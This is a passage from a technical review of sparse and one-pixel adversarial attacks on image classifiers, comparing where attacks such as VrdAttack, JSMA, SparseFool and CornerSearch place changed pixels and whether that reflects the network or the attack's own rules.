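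The pixels that VrdAttack finds lie close together, despite the penalty for crowding. The average distance between two successful changes was 5.8 to 6.5 pixels, compared with an average of almost 17 for two points placed at random in a 32 by 32 picture, so the weak points form patches.

On ImageNet, vulnerable pixels are much rarer. VrdAttack fooled AlexNet on 11.7% of pictures and ResNet50 on 10.7%. In the average vulnerable picture, it found 28.5 vulnerable pixels for AlexNet and 21.6 for ResNet50, out of 50,176. Zhao and colleagues measured the background shares only on CIFAR-10, so the claim that weak points are often in the background is based on very small pictures.

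Allowing slightly larger changes makes far more of a picture vulnerable. With 2 by 2 patches instead of single pixels, the success rate on CIFAR-10 rose to between 51% and 83%, and the successful patches in an average vulnerable picture covered 106 to 171 pixels, or up to a sixth of the image. The location of weak points therefore depends on how large a change the attacker may make, as well as on the network.

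### How much background there is

Zhao and colleagues do not report how much of the pictures the background covers, so nobody can calculate its enrichment ratio or tell whether its share of 29% to 40% is high. The ratio would be as follows for three assumed background areas:

| Network | Background covers 30% | Background covers 50% | Background covers 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
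| NiN | 1.32 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| VGG16 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Vulnerable pixels would fall disproportionately in the background on all three networks only if the background covered less than 29.2% of the picture. If it covers half, a pixel on the object is about 2.4 times as likely to be vulnerable on ResNet18 as a pixel in the background. CIFAR-10 pictures show their objects fairly close up, but animals and aircraft usually leave much of the square empty, so an average background of less than 30% seems unlikely.

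The crowding penalty probably also inflates the background share. Where many vulnerable pixels lie close together, VrdAttack discards some of them in favor of isolated ones elsewhere. If the dense patches are mostly on the object, the method undercounts object pixels more than background pixels. The exhaustive search has no such penalty, so it would give a fairer background share, but Zhao and colleagues report only how many pixels it found and how far apart they were.

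The other background figure, the 61% to 67% of vulnerable pictures with at least one vulnerable background pixel, is even easier to reach, because each picture has about 40 vulnerable pixels and needs only one in the background to count. If every pixel were equally likely to be vulnerable, independently of the others, nearly every vulnerable picture would count. The actual percentage is lower because vulnerable pixels occur in patches.

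Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, compared the two regions more directly by attacking each separately. They also used GrabCut and differential evolution, but counted a candidate's change only if it fell in the allowed region. One-pixel attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures had the following results.

| Network | Anywhere | Object only | Background only |
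|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| NiN | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG16 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |

Restricting the attack to the object hardly weakened it, while restricting it to the background cut its success by more than half. Wang and colleagues conclude that the object is far more vulnerable because it carries more of the picture's meaning. Like Zhao and colleagues, they do not report how large each region was, which matters because a larger region gives the attack more pixels to try. But if the background covers about half of the picture, both experiments suggest that the object is more vulnerable.

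Some background attacks may have failed because the search didn't find the right pixels or colors. On VGG16, changing three background pixels fooled the network on 51.4% of pictures, but changing five fooled it on only 48.2%. Any three-pixel attack is also possible with five pixels, because two can be left as they were, so the search must have missed some attacks that would have worked. When background attacks succeeded, the network was about as confident in the wrong label (64% to 75%) as it was after attacks on the object (64% to 71%).

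### Whether a vulnerable background means reliance on it

Beyond identifying weak points, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a network with vulnerable background pixels may depend too much on irrelevant details and may have learned particular backgrounds from its training pictures. If so, vulnerable background pixels would be a warning sign about the network's ordinary predictions as well as about attacks.

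A successful attack on a background pixel may reveal little about how the network uses the background, because the attack neither removes the background nor replaces it with another plausible one. In Su and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, successful attacks changed the pixel's colour channels by 123 to 145 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255. A change that large leaves a conspicuous dot in a blue sky, and the network's mistake shows how it reacts to that dot.

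A network that recognises ships by the sea around them should tolerate a single changed pixel there quite well, because the sea fills hundreds of pixels and the others stay the same. To flip the label, the new colour has to do more than remove one pixel's worth of evidence, perhaps by activating filters that respond to small bright spots or sharp edges.

The confidence drops also don't show which region matters more. Zhao and colleagues consider it notable that background pixels still lower confidence in the true label by 54.6 points on average, but this average includes only pixels that flip the label. If a network is 98% sure of "ship", another label cannot become the top prediction until "ship" falls below 50%, a drop of more than 48 points. Any pixel that flips a confident prediction therefore causes a large drop, wherever it is. Comparing the importance of the two regions would require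 the average effect of all the pixels in each, including those that fail to change the label.

The pairs of labels give better evidence of what the classifier relies on. When the attack turned cats into dogs or dogs into cats, it mostly changed pixels on the animal. It could often turn ships into planes by changing the background, but turning planes into ships was less common. Su and colleagues had already noticed that ships became planes much more easily than the reverse.

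Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to what the training pictures contain. In a sample with 100 pictures of each class, they found sky in 81% of plane pictures and about 60% of ship pictures, and sea in 90% of ship pictures but 7% of plane pictures. Ship pictures therefore often contain part of a plane's usual setting, but the reverse is rare. If the networks have learned to associate these settings with the classes, a ship's background would be a sensible place to change pixels to push the prediction towards "plane".

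This account is plausible and more specific than the general claim about over-reliance. But planes, birds and ships, the classes with the most background vulnerabilities, probably also have the most background, since people photograph them from a distance against open sky or water. Correcting each class for its background area would show how much of the pattern remains. A more direct test would paste the ships onto other backgrounds, using the method of Fatima and colleagues. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the classifier should lose more accuracy on ships with vulnerable sky pixels than on ships without them.

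### Neighbouring pixels and receptive fields

Vulnerable pixels occur in patches, which suggests that the weakness extends over a small region. Vargas and Su (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*. For each successful one-pixel attack, they applied the same colour change to one of the eight adjacent pixels and, separately, to a pixel chosen at random from the whole image.

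| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, share of 5,000 pictures | 59% | 33% |
| Same change on an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change on a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

They repeated the changes only on pictures where the original attack had worked, 2,934 for LeNet (a small early network) and 1,638 for ResNet. Changing an adjacent pixel worked about a third of the time without any new search, seven to ten times as often as changing a random pixel.

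Vargas and Su attribute this to receptive fields. The receptive field of a unit in a convolutional network is the part of the image that can affect that unit. Each unit in the first layer takes input from a small window of the image, and units in later layers combine the results from many windows, so their receptive fields are larger. Two adjacent pixels share most of these windows. Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable parts of a network are certain receptive fields rather than single pixels or neurons.

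The comparison with random pixels supports this view. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so the same colour change has the same effect on the first layer's output, before any further processing, wherever it occurs except near the edges. If a bright dot were enough to cause a misclassification by itself, it should work almost anywhere. It rarely does, so success depends on what surrounds the dot and on how later layers use that part of the picture.

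But the attack failed on about two thirds of the adjacent pixels. Vargas and Su did not adjust the colour, so some of these attempts might have worked with a slightly different one. The exact position evidently still matters, and saying that some receptive fields are vulnerable describes the pattern better than it explains it. Vargas and Su also see the similar success rates for LeNet and ResNet as a sign that receptive fields are responsible, but two networks are too few to rule out coincidence.

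To follow a changed pixel through the network, Vargas and Su introduced propagation maps. A propagation map compares a layer's feature maps for the original picture, Aₖ, with those for the attacked picture, A′ₖ, at each position p:

PM(p) = maxₖ |Aₖ(p) − A′ₖ(p)|

The maximum comes from the feature map that changed most at that position. A second version averages the differences over all the feature maps. In a successful attack on a ResNet, the change began as a small spot and grew from layer to layer, until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the positions in the last layer.

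Changing a pixel in the sky beside a plane can alter the network's internal representation of the area containing the plane. The attack may then work by disturbing the evidence from the plane itself, even though the pixel lies outside its outline. Zhao and colleagues could check this by measuring how far each vulnerable background pixel is from the object. If most are within a few pixels of the outline, dependence on the background would be a poor explanation for the attack's success.

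But a change can spread through the network without the attack succeeding. When Vargas and Su moved the changed pixel so that attacks failed, the change almost disappeared before the last layer in one case, but in two others it spread as strongly as in the successful attack. One of these two lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 52%, the other only from 100% to 99%. The average difference in each layer was also similar for successful and failed attacks. A large disturbance in the last layer can evidently leave the margin almost unchanged, presumably because it raises and lowers the competing scores by similar amounts or affects features that matter little for those scores.

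### Why successful pixels gather near the centre

Vargas and Su also averaged the propagation maps of the 318 attacks that succeeded out of 1,000 attempts on a ResNet. In the first layers, where the change is still close to the pixel that caused it, these attacks were concentrated near the centre of the picture. In the 2019 version of the paper, Vargas and Su added that the 682 failed attacks tended to be farther from the centre and more evenly spread.

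Alatalo, Kokkonen and colleagues (2021) attacked a classifier of breast-tissue images in *Chromatic and Spatial Analysis of One-Pixel Attacks Against an Image Classifier*, and the successful pixels also lay near the centre of the image.

The object in a CIFAR-10 picture is usually near the centre, so central pixels are more likely to belong to it. If the tissue images are cropped around the cells that the classifier has to judge, their central pixels are also more likely to show those cells. In both cases, the central position of the attacked pixels would fit the view that they mark useful evidence.

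The network's structure could also explain why weak points are near the center. A typical filter covers a window of 3 by 3 pixels. As it moves across the picture one pixel at a time, an interior pixel appears in nine windows and a corner pixel in only four, even when the network adds a border of zeros around the picture. This difference grows over several layers, so a changed pixel near the edge can affect the result through fewer routes. Such a network would have central weak points even if the objects were not in the middle.

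Either explanation would affect the background shares too. Much of the background lies near the edges, so part of the difference between object and background could be a difference between centre and edge. A researcher could separate the two effects by attacking pictures with the object moved to one side and checking whether the vulnerable pixels move with it.

### How much the weak points differ between networks

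Zhao and colleagues found that different networks have few vulnerable pixels in common. ResNet18 and NiN shared 7.9% of theirs, ResNet18 and VGG16 6.2%, and VGG16 and NiN 5.4%. Only 1.2% were common to all three. If these pixels came from something in the picture or the dataset, the networks should have them in the same places.

These overlaps are still larger than chance would produce. Zhao and colleagues do not state the exact denominator for their percentages, but if each network had about 40 vulnerable pixels scattered at random over the same picture, two networks would share about 2% of their combined pixels, and all three would share about 0.05%. Some of the excess may arise because vulnerable pixels in all three networks tend to lie near the centre or on the object.

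The networks agreed less than one might expect even on which pictures are vulnerable. VGG16 and NiN both had vulnerable pixels on 19.3% of the pictures, and VGG16 and ResNet18 on 16.5%. Multiplying the networks' separate attack success rates gives 19.6% and 17.1%, so these overlaps are about what we would expect if vulnerability were independent between networks. ResNet18 and NiN overlapped on 14.0%, more than the expected 9.3%.

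This is good evidence that many weak points are specific to a particular trained network. It does not rule out a shared dependence on background, because two networks could both associate sky with planes and still have weak points in different parts of the sky. Comparing larger regions, or the share of attacked pixels that fall in the background of each picture, would show whether the networks have such a pattern in common.

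The weak points also depend on which wrong label the attack is aiming for. In the targeted attacks, only 1.9% to 3.0% of the vulnerable positions could produce more than one target label. Positions that work for several labels, like those Fan and colleagues found, are rare when the attack can change only one pixel. For example, a pixel that can change the label from ship to plane can seldom also change it to truck.

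### Background pixels after adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack by training it on pictures that an attack has altered. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet18 with two versions, PGD and TRADES, which prepare the network for small changes to all the pixels at once. Both also helped against large changes to a single pixel, though neither was designed for them.

| | Standard training | PGD | TRADES |
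|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with at least one vulnerable pixel | 28.4% | 14.0% | 9.7% |
| Vulnerable pixels per vulnerable picture | 37.3 | 29.0 | 17.8 |
| Share of vulnerable pixels in the background | 29.2% | 49.2% | 53.6% |
| Average confidence drop, object pixels | 74.1 points | 31.4 points | 5.0 points |
| Average confidence drop, background pixels | 58.3 points | 20.9 points | 7.6 points |

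The background share rose from 29.2% to about half after adversarial training because the number of vulnerable pixels fell by a larger proportion on the object than in the background. Multiplying out the other rows gives roughly 3,100 vulnerable background pixels per 1,000 pictures after standard training, 2,000 after PGD and 930 after TRADES. On the object, the number falls from about 7,500 to 2,100 after PGD and 800 after TRADES. Adversarial training therefore probably doesn't make networks depend more on the background.

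Zhao and colleagues similarly describe the change as a larger drop in sensitivity on the object than around it. They recommend training with larger changes to the background to correct the imbalance. But if the background covers half of the picture, the enrichment ratios after training are 0.98 for PGD and 1.07 for TRADES, so vulnerable pixels have become about equally common in both regions.

After TRADES training, the attack lowers confidence by only 5 to 8 points, which can flip a label only if another label was already close behind. The pictures that remain vulnerable are therefore mostly ones where two labels were nearly tied. Many minor disturbances could change the label of such a picture, so the position of a pixel that does gives little information about what the network used to recognise the object.

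## The view that the attack's own rules decide where the pixels fall

On this view, the network determines only which sets of pixels could be changed to flip a label. When there are many such sets, the attack's rules determine which one it changes. One attack ranks colour values by their gradients, another tries pixels at random, and a third cannot change pixels in smooth areas. An attack's formulas often show which pixels it will tend to change before anyone runs it on a network.

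### Ranking colour values by their gradients

The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), one of the earliest sparse attacks, moves a picture towards a chosen wrong label. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, describe its rule in words: it changes the pixels that raise the output for the target label while tending to lower the outputs for the others. The usual formula is:

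saliency of i = aᵢ × |bᵢ| if aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0, and 0 otherwise

Here aᵢ is the derivative of the target label's output with respect to colour value i, and bᵢ is the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs.

The second condition can exclude very effective pixels. Suppose that increasing one colour value raises the target's score at a rate of 5 and lowers the true label's score at a rate of 4, but also slightly raises hundreds of unrelated labels' scores, at a combined rate of 6. Then bᵢ is 2, and JSMA gives the value a saliency of zero, even though increasing it would close the gap between the true label and the target very quickly. If the attack uses probabilities instead of raw scores, the outputs add up to 1, so bᵢ equals −aᵢ and the saliency becomes aᵢ². The same network can therefore produce two different rankings, depending on whether the formula uses raw scores or probabilities.

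JSMA also scores colour values in pairs, so a value that would score zero alone can still be selected for change if its partner offsets it. An ImageNet picture has more than 11 billion such pairs, so comparisons of sparse attacks often leave JSMA out on large pictures.

*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) introduced an attack of the same name that avoids this drawback by treating the network's decision boundary as flat. It first runs an older attack, DeepFool, which changes all the pixels slightly until the label changes. At that point, SparseFool computes how fast each colour value moves the picture from the old label to the new one. These rates define a flat approximation of the boundary. SparseFool then takes the colour value with the largest rate and changes it by the amount needed to reach the flat boundary. If the value hits the limit of the colour range first,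 SparseFool leaves it there and moves on to the value with the next largest rate. If it reaches the flat boundary and the label hasn't changed, it starts again with a new approximation.

This procedure ranks colour values by steepness and ignores how far each can still move. Suppose the picture has to cross a gap of 2, and two values close it at rates of 10 and 8 per unit. The first can move by only 0.05 before reaching its limit, which closes 0.5 of the gap. The second closes the remaining 1.5 by moving about 0.19. It could have closed the whole gap alone by moving 0.25, but the first value stays in the support because it ranked higher. Someone who read the support as a list of important pixels would include one that contributed little and that the attack did not need.

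The limits on colour also affect how many pixels an attack of this kind changes. Modas and colleagues first tried a version without the limits. It changed 0.037% of the pixels on average and fooled VGG-16 on almost every ImageNet picture, but on only 13% of them when they forced its colours back into the valid range. SparseFool, which keeps colours within that range throughout, changed 0.18% of the pixels in the median picture, about five times as many.

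### Trying pixels one at a time or at random

CornerSearch, the unconstrained attack from Croce and Hein, uses no gradients. It changes each pixel of the original picture to the eight most extreme colours (black, white, pure red and so on), one pixel at a time, and records the scores. For a CIFAR-10 picture this means 8,192 trials. If no single change flips the label, the program keeps the 100 most damaging changes and tries random combinations of them, starting with two pixels and adding more until the label flips. The change ranked i out of N has this chance of being drawn:

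P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N²

When N is 100, the top change is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the last one, and the top half of the list accounts for 75% of the draws.

Every pixel gets the same number of trials, so the first step doesn't favour any part of the picture, but the resulting list favours pixels that do damage on their own. If two pixels have no effect separately but flip the label together, CornerSearch will never try them as a pair, because neither is on the list. Each pixel can appear on the list with up to eight colours, so the 100 changes could cover as few as 13 pixels.

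Sparse-RS, which swaps some of its current pixels for random ones and keeps the swap if the loss falls, has nearly the opposite bias. It evaluates each swap with all the other changes in place, so it can find combinations, but it never checks that every pixel in the support is useful. If it starts with 50 random pixels and flips the label after ten successful one-pixel swaps, at least 40 of the 50 positions come from the random start, and some of those may not help. The support will therefore look more scattered in a picture that is easy to attack than in one that is hard to attack, where the program has replaced more of the starting pixels.

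Croce and Hein ran five attacks on the same Network in Network model, using the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images: CornerSearch, SparseFool, JSMA, a pixel-counting version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the Pointwise attack. The last two start from a successful perturbation and try to shrink it. All five succeeded on more than 99% of the images the model had classified correctly.

| Attack | Mean pixel count | Median pixel count |
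|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 54.5 | 47 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 16.55 | 11 |
| SparseFool | 16.10 | 12 |
| Pointwise | 4.63 | 3 |
| CornerSearch | 2.75 | 2 |

In an image where JSMA changes 47 pixels and CornerSearch changes two, CornerSearch leaves at least 45 of JSMA's pixels untouched. Those pixels may all have helped JSMA, since many weak changes can add up. But both attacks target the same network, so the network cannot explain why one map of "important" pixels has 47 points and the other has two.

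Which attack changes fewer pixels also depends on the dataset. Modas and colleagues extended the one-pixel attack to change as many pixels as it needed and compared it with SparseFool. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the extended attack changed 0.2% of the pixels and SparseFool changed 1.27%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the extended attack changed 9.43% and SparseFool only 1.66%. They ran the extended attack, which is slower, on just 100 samples, but the reversal is large. An attack that changes close to the minimum number of pixels on one dataset can therefore change far more than necessary on another.

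### A rule that forces changes into texture

Croce and Hein built a version of CornerSearch to be hard to see, and it is the clearest case of an attack's rules deciding where the pixels fall. People notice odd pixels in a clear sky or along a straight edge, so this version limits each change according to how much the colours vary nearby.

For each colour value, the program calculates the standard deviation of three values in a row: the pixel and its left and right neighbours. It does the same for the pixel and its neighbours above and below. With σˣ and σʸ for these two results at pixel i in channel j, the local variation is:

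σᵢⱼ = √min(σˣᵢⱼ, σʸᵢⱼ)

The attack may then change the colour value xᵢⱼ only to

yᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ) xᵢⱼ, with λᵢ between −κ and κ

The constant κ sets the overall strength, and Croce and Hein used 0.4 for CIFAR-10. Because λᵢ is the same for all three channels, the pixel becomes brighter or darker but keeps roughly the same colour.

The table below applies the formulas to four grey pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It uses κ = 0.4 and standard deviations computed with a divisor of three.

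| Location | Pixel | Left, right | Above, below | σˣ | σʸ | σ | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat patch | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight vertical edge | 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.283 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Textured patch | 0.6 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.163 | 0.082 | 0.286 | 0.069 |
| Diagonal edge | 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.532 | 0.170 |

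In the flat patch, both standard deviations are zero, so the attack cannot change the pixel. At the vertical edge, the colours vary from left to right but not from top to bottom, so the smaller standard deviation is zero and the pixel again cannot change. In the textured patch, the colours vary in both directions, and the pixel can move by up to 0.069, or about 17 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. These results hold for any classifier, because the formulas use only the picture. In a real photograph, faint noise leaves few patches perfectly flat, so limits that would otherwise be zero are usually just very tight.

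The diagonal edge has the loosest limit, about two and a half times that of the textured patch. Rotating a picture by 45 degrees can therefore make a forbidden edge one of the easiest places to attack. This change in the limit does not depend on the network, although the network might also respond somewhat differently to the rotated picture. The formula for colour pictures also multiplies the change by the pixel's own value, so a completely black pixel stays black even in a busy texture.

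If the pixels that the attack may change cover 40% of a picture, every attacked pixel will fall within that 40%, and the enrichment ratio will be 2.5. A researcher who didn't know about the bound might report that the classifier depends heavily on texture. Croce and Hein's pictures of handwritten digits could be misread in a similar way. On MNIST, this version of the attack leaves alone both the background far from the digit and the uniform areas inside the strokes, so its changes fall on the outlines. The attack would produce this pattern for any network it managed to fool, so the pattern doesn't show that the network reads digits by their outlines.

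Without the local bound, the same search changes pixels that the bound would have ruled out. Unconstrained CornerSearch may place any colour anywhere, and in one of Croce and Hein's examples its changes are conspicuous along straight edges. They also ran a version that limits every change to the same small amount, whatever the surroundings, and in some pictures it changed pixels in a uniform background. The network was therefore open to attack in smooth areas too, which could not be detected with the texture-bound attack.

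The local bound makes the attack much weaker. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, unconstrained CornerSearch reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 2.2% by changing up to 10 pixels. With the local bound, accuracy was still 52.4% when the attack could change up to 100 pixels. The bound restricts the size of each change as well as its position, so this gap doesn't show that the most vulnerable pixels lie outside the texture. A fairer test would restrict changes to textured pixels but allow any colour there.

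Even among the permitted pixels, the search method affects the result. Under the same bound, a second, gradient-based attack lowered accuracy to 27.6%, so CornerSearch had missed a successful attack within the permitted areas for at least a quarter of the pictures. The two attacks also left different patterns. The gradient attack always used its full budget of pixels and, according to Croce and Hein, may gain by pushing neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. CornerSearch does not take into account which pixels are neighbours, and it mostly used only part of its budget.

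GreedyFool, an attack from 2020, takes a softer approach to the same problem by using a map, learned by a separate network, of where people are less likely to notice a change. If two pixels would lower the margin equally, the attack favours the one that is harder to see. A very damaging pixel in a smooth area can still be chosen, so the locations depend on both the classifier's sensitivity and the map's estimate of visibility. To separate these influences, a researcher would have to run the attack again without the map. Fan and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they attacked the conch with and without a heavier penalty on smooth areas.

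### Comparing attacks on the same network

Prakash and colleagues made an early attempt to compare where different attacks place their perturbations. For each of several attacks, they mapped the average perturbation over many ImageNet pictures, then compared these maps with a map of where the main objects usually were. They concluded that most attacks search the whole picture regardless of where the object is.

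The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. JSMA was the only sparse attack in it, and the others (DeepFool, L-BFGS, Carlini–Wagner and versions of the fast gradient sign method) change most or all of the pixels. The paper gives no numbers for the maps, and averaging over many pictures hides whether the changed pixels fall on the object. If an attack hit the object in every picture but the objects were in different places, the average would look spread out, much like that of an attack that ignored objects.

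Prakash and colleagues also used the idea in a defence, which gives somewhat firmer evidence. The defence replaces a small number of pixels with randomly chosen neighbours to try to disrupt the perturbation. When they aimed the replacements away from the object, the share of attacked pictures that regained their correct label rose from 93.1% to 95.2% for Carlini–Wagner and from 88.0% to 91.2% for an iterative gradient attack, but fell from 91.4% to 91.1% for DeepFool. The gains are small, and leaving the object intact might help recognition even if the perturbation were evenly spread.

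Recent work allows closer comparisons, though mostly of how concentrated the changes are. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied the formula that measures the size of a perturbation:

size = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1, ten pixel changes of 0.1 have the same p-norm as one change of 1. At p = 2, the norm of the single large change is about three times as large, which favors spreading the changes over more pixels. Duhme and colleagues tried values of p between 1 and 2 on nine networks and four datasets. For each combination, they set the attack strength so that accuracy fell to a third of its original level, which made the attacks about equally effective.

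Higher values of p gave smoother perturbations. Lower values generally gave sparser ones, but the two sparsity measures peaked near p = 1.3 instead of at 1. Both measures are higher when the change is concentrated in a few colour values, even if the rest are not exactly zero. The best compromise between sparsity and smoothness was at p between 1.3 and 1.5. It was close to 1.3 for the convolutional networks and usually between 1.4 and 1.5 for the transformers, so the network also had some influence.

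The odd behaviour near p = 1 comes largely from a change of algorithm. Duhme and colleagues used ℓ1-APGD at exactly 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe at 1.01 and above. The limits on the attack at p = 1 and p = 1.01 are almost identical, but ℓ1-APGD changed more pixels on most networks. (One sentence in the paper has this reversed, which contradicts the pixel counts and the rest of the discussion.) In their example pictures, ℓ1-APGD also focused its changes more on the conspicuous parts of the object. This difference largely disappeared on adversarially trained networks.

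This comes close to showing directly that the search can move the pixels on or off the object while the network and the size limit stay nearly the same. But Duhme and colleagues judged the locations by eye. Counting how many of each program's changes fell on the object would make the finding much stronger.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the size limit at p = 1 and added a cap on how far any single colour value could move. An L1 budget of 20 would let an attack move 20 colour values all the way from black to full brightness, or 2,000 values by 0.01 each. The cap rules out the first option. To describe how widely an attack spreads its changes, Shirian and colleagues use the effective support:

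effective support = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|)² / Σᵢ δᵢ²

If an attack changes 50 colour values by the same amount, the effective support is 50. If one change is far larger than the rest, the effective support falls towards 1.

In tests of three attacks on six ordinary networks, all 18 combinations kept at least 95% of the attack's original success under a cap of 32/255 or tighter. The median combination kept 97%, while the largest change shrank by about 80% and the effective support nearly tripled. The large isolated changes that these attacks normally make therefore result more from the search method than from what the network requires.

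Their best control compares two attacks on the same picture with the same total change. For each successful capped attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50, they measured the total change it used and gave the uncapped version of the same program that budget. The uncapped version succeeded on 97% of these pictures. Its median effective support was 215 colour values, compared with 1,770 for the capped version. A concentrated perturbation or one spread over about eight times as many values could therefore fool the same network on the same picture.

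With the attack FMN-L1 on CIFAR-10, clipping the finished perturbation to the cap left a success rate of 3.8%, while searching again within the cap gave a rate 88 percentage points higher. Clipping removes part of the total change, whereas a new search can move that part to other colour values.

The results also suggest that these searches are incomplete. Any perturbation allowed under a cap is also allowed without one, so a perfect search would succeed at least as often without the cap. But on a vision transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of the pictures without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped search must have missed many successful perturbations. In a similar case on a ResNet-50, running the search five times instead of once narrowed the gap from 4 percentage points to 2.

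The effective support in these experiments measures how concentrated a perturbation is, not where it lies. Even 1,770 colour values are only about 1.2% of an ImageNet picture, so the spread-out perturbation might lie entirely on a dog's face, around the same few pixels as the concentrated one. In that case the network would determine which region is changed, and the attack's rules how many pixels. How freely an attack can redistribute its changes also depends on the network. On two transformers trained to resist small changes to all the pixels, the strongest attack in the study could not keep 95% of its success under any of the caps tested.

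### What the rules cannot explain

An attack's placement rules matter only among pixels where a change would help fool the network. The attack restricted to textured areas failed on about half of the CIFAR-10 pictures, because restricting where an attack can make changes doesn't make the network sensitive to changes there.

Modas and colleagues tested how much the choice of pixels matters. In each of 4,000 ImageNet pictures, they set randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255, changing as many values as SparseFool did in the median picture. These random changes fooled four networks on only 10% to 18% of the pictures, while SparseFool succeeded on all of them, so its positions and values clearly reflect something about the network. But in the pictures where random changes also worked, the location of a successful change means very little.

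Locations that several networks share are harder to attribute to an attack's peculiarities. When Modas and colleagues attacked animal pictures with SparseFool, the changes tended to gather around important areas such as the head, although in many cases they also spread to other parts. SparseFool contains no rule about heads. In their examples of a Chihuahua and an ostrich, the changes lay around the important areas on VGG-16, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161, but they concentrated or spread differently on each network. Since each comparison used the same attack and picture, these differences must come from the networks.

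The evidence for the shared part is thin. It consists of example pictures, and the later thesis that includes this work, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, calls the link between changed pixels and meaningful features a "qualitative correlation". Modas and colleagues also tested whether changes made for one network fooled the others. The random changes provide a baseline for their results. The table shows the share of pictures on which each network's label changed.

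| Network tested | Random changes | SparseFool on VGG-16 | SparseFool on ResNet-101 | SparseFool on DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 18.2% | 100% | 25.3% | 28.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 13.2% | 10.8% | 100% | 17.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 14.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% | 100% |

In three of the six transfers, SparseFool's changes did worse than random ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because the random changes always used extreme values and their number differed a little between networks. Still, if the three networks shared the same weak pixels, SparseFool's changes would probably beat random ones in all six transfers. Modas and colleagues conclude that the networks share some information but that the perturbations depend mostly on the network.

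The attack's rules may even have contributed to the clustering of changed pixels on animals' heads. SparseFool is untargeted, so it moves a picture toward the label whose boundary is closest, and for an animal that label often belongs to a similar animal. The Chihuahua became a French bulldog and the ostrich became a crane. Prakash and colleagues found that in 38% of cases the label after an attack was the network's second choice for the original picture, and such labels are often closely related, like the Indian and the African elephant. Imtiaz and colleagues found that changes clustered on an animal's face when the target was another animal, so an attack that always moves toward the closest label would probably change pixels on many faces with any network that groups similar animals together.

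### Measuring the overlap between attacks

Running different attacks on the same pictures and counting the positions they share would be the most direct way to settle how much the rules matter. The comparisons by Croce and Hein and by Modas and colleagues report success rates and pixel counts for several attacks, but not the number of shared positions.

A good test would give every attack the same number of pixels, say 50, and the same range of colours. Without this, JSMA's 47 pixels and CornerSearch's two could never overlap much, however well they agreed. Each attack would run several times with different random seeds. For two supports A and B, the overlap is the number of positions in both divided by the number in either:

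overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two random sets of 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture share a pixel only about once in 20 pictures, so even a small overlap would be far above chance. But adjacent pixels often work equally well, so requiring an exact match may be too strict. A second count could treat two pixels as matching if they lie within three rows and three columns of each other. By chance, about 5% of the pixels in one set would then have a match in the other. The random pixels should also lie at the same distances from the centre as the attacked pixels.

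We can compare how much the pixels chosen by different attacks overlap on one network with how much one attack's pixels overlap across networks. If JSMA and CornerSearch agree on a ResNet more than JSMA agrees with itself on a ResNet and a VGG, the network has more influence on the locations. If JSMA's pixels stay the same when the network changes but differ from CornerSearch's, JSMA's rules have more influence. For the texture-bound attack, the overlap across networks would probably be high, because the formula allows changes to the same small set of pixels on every network.

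Repeated runs of one attack would show how much of the pixel placement is due to chance. Croce and Hein ran CornerSearch ten times on CIFAR-10, and the average number of changed pixels barely varied (mean 2.71, standard deviation 0.02), but they did not report whether the positions were the same each time. High agreement between runs would not by itself show that the network determines the positions, since the one-pixel attack also kept returning to the same few pixels when many others would have worked.

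## Whether attacked pixels coincide with saliency and attribution maps

If attacked pixels mark the parts of an image that a classifier uses, they should coincide with attribution maps, which researchers draw to show those parts. Papers disagree on whether they do, partly because they use similar words for three different comparisons. Some compare the attacked pixels with a map of the unaltered image, and others compare the map before an attack with the map after it. The third comparison is between the effect that the gradient predicts for changing a pixel and the actual effect.

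### Attacked pixels on the map of the clean picture

*Visualizing One Pixel Attack Using Adversarial Maps* (Wang, Sun and Wang, 2020) recorded where one-pixel attacks succeed. Its pixel adversarial maps show the colour changes that worked, and its probability adversarial maps show how confident the network became in the target label. The successful attacks always formed regions, like the patches that VrdAttack found later. Attacks on high-saliency areas were more likely to succeed.

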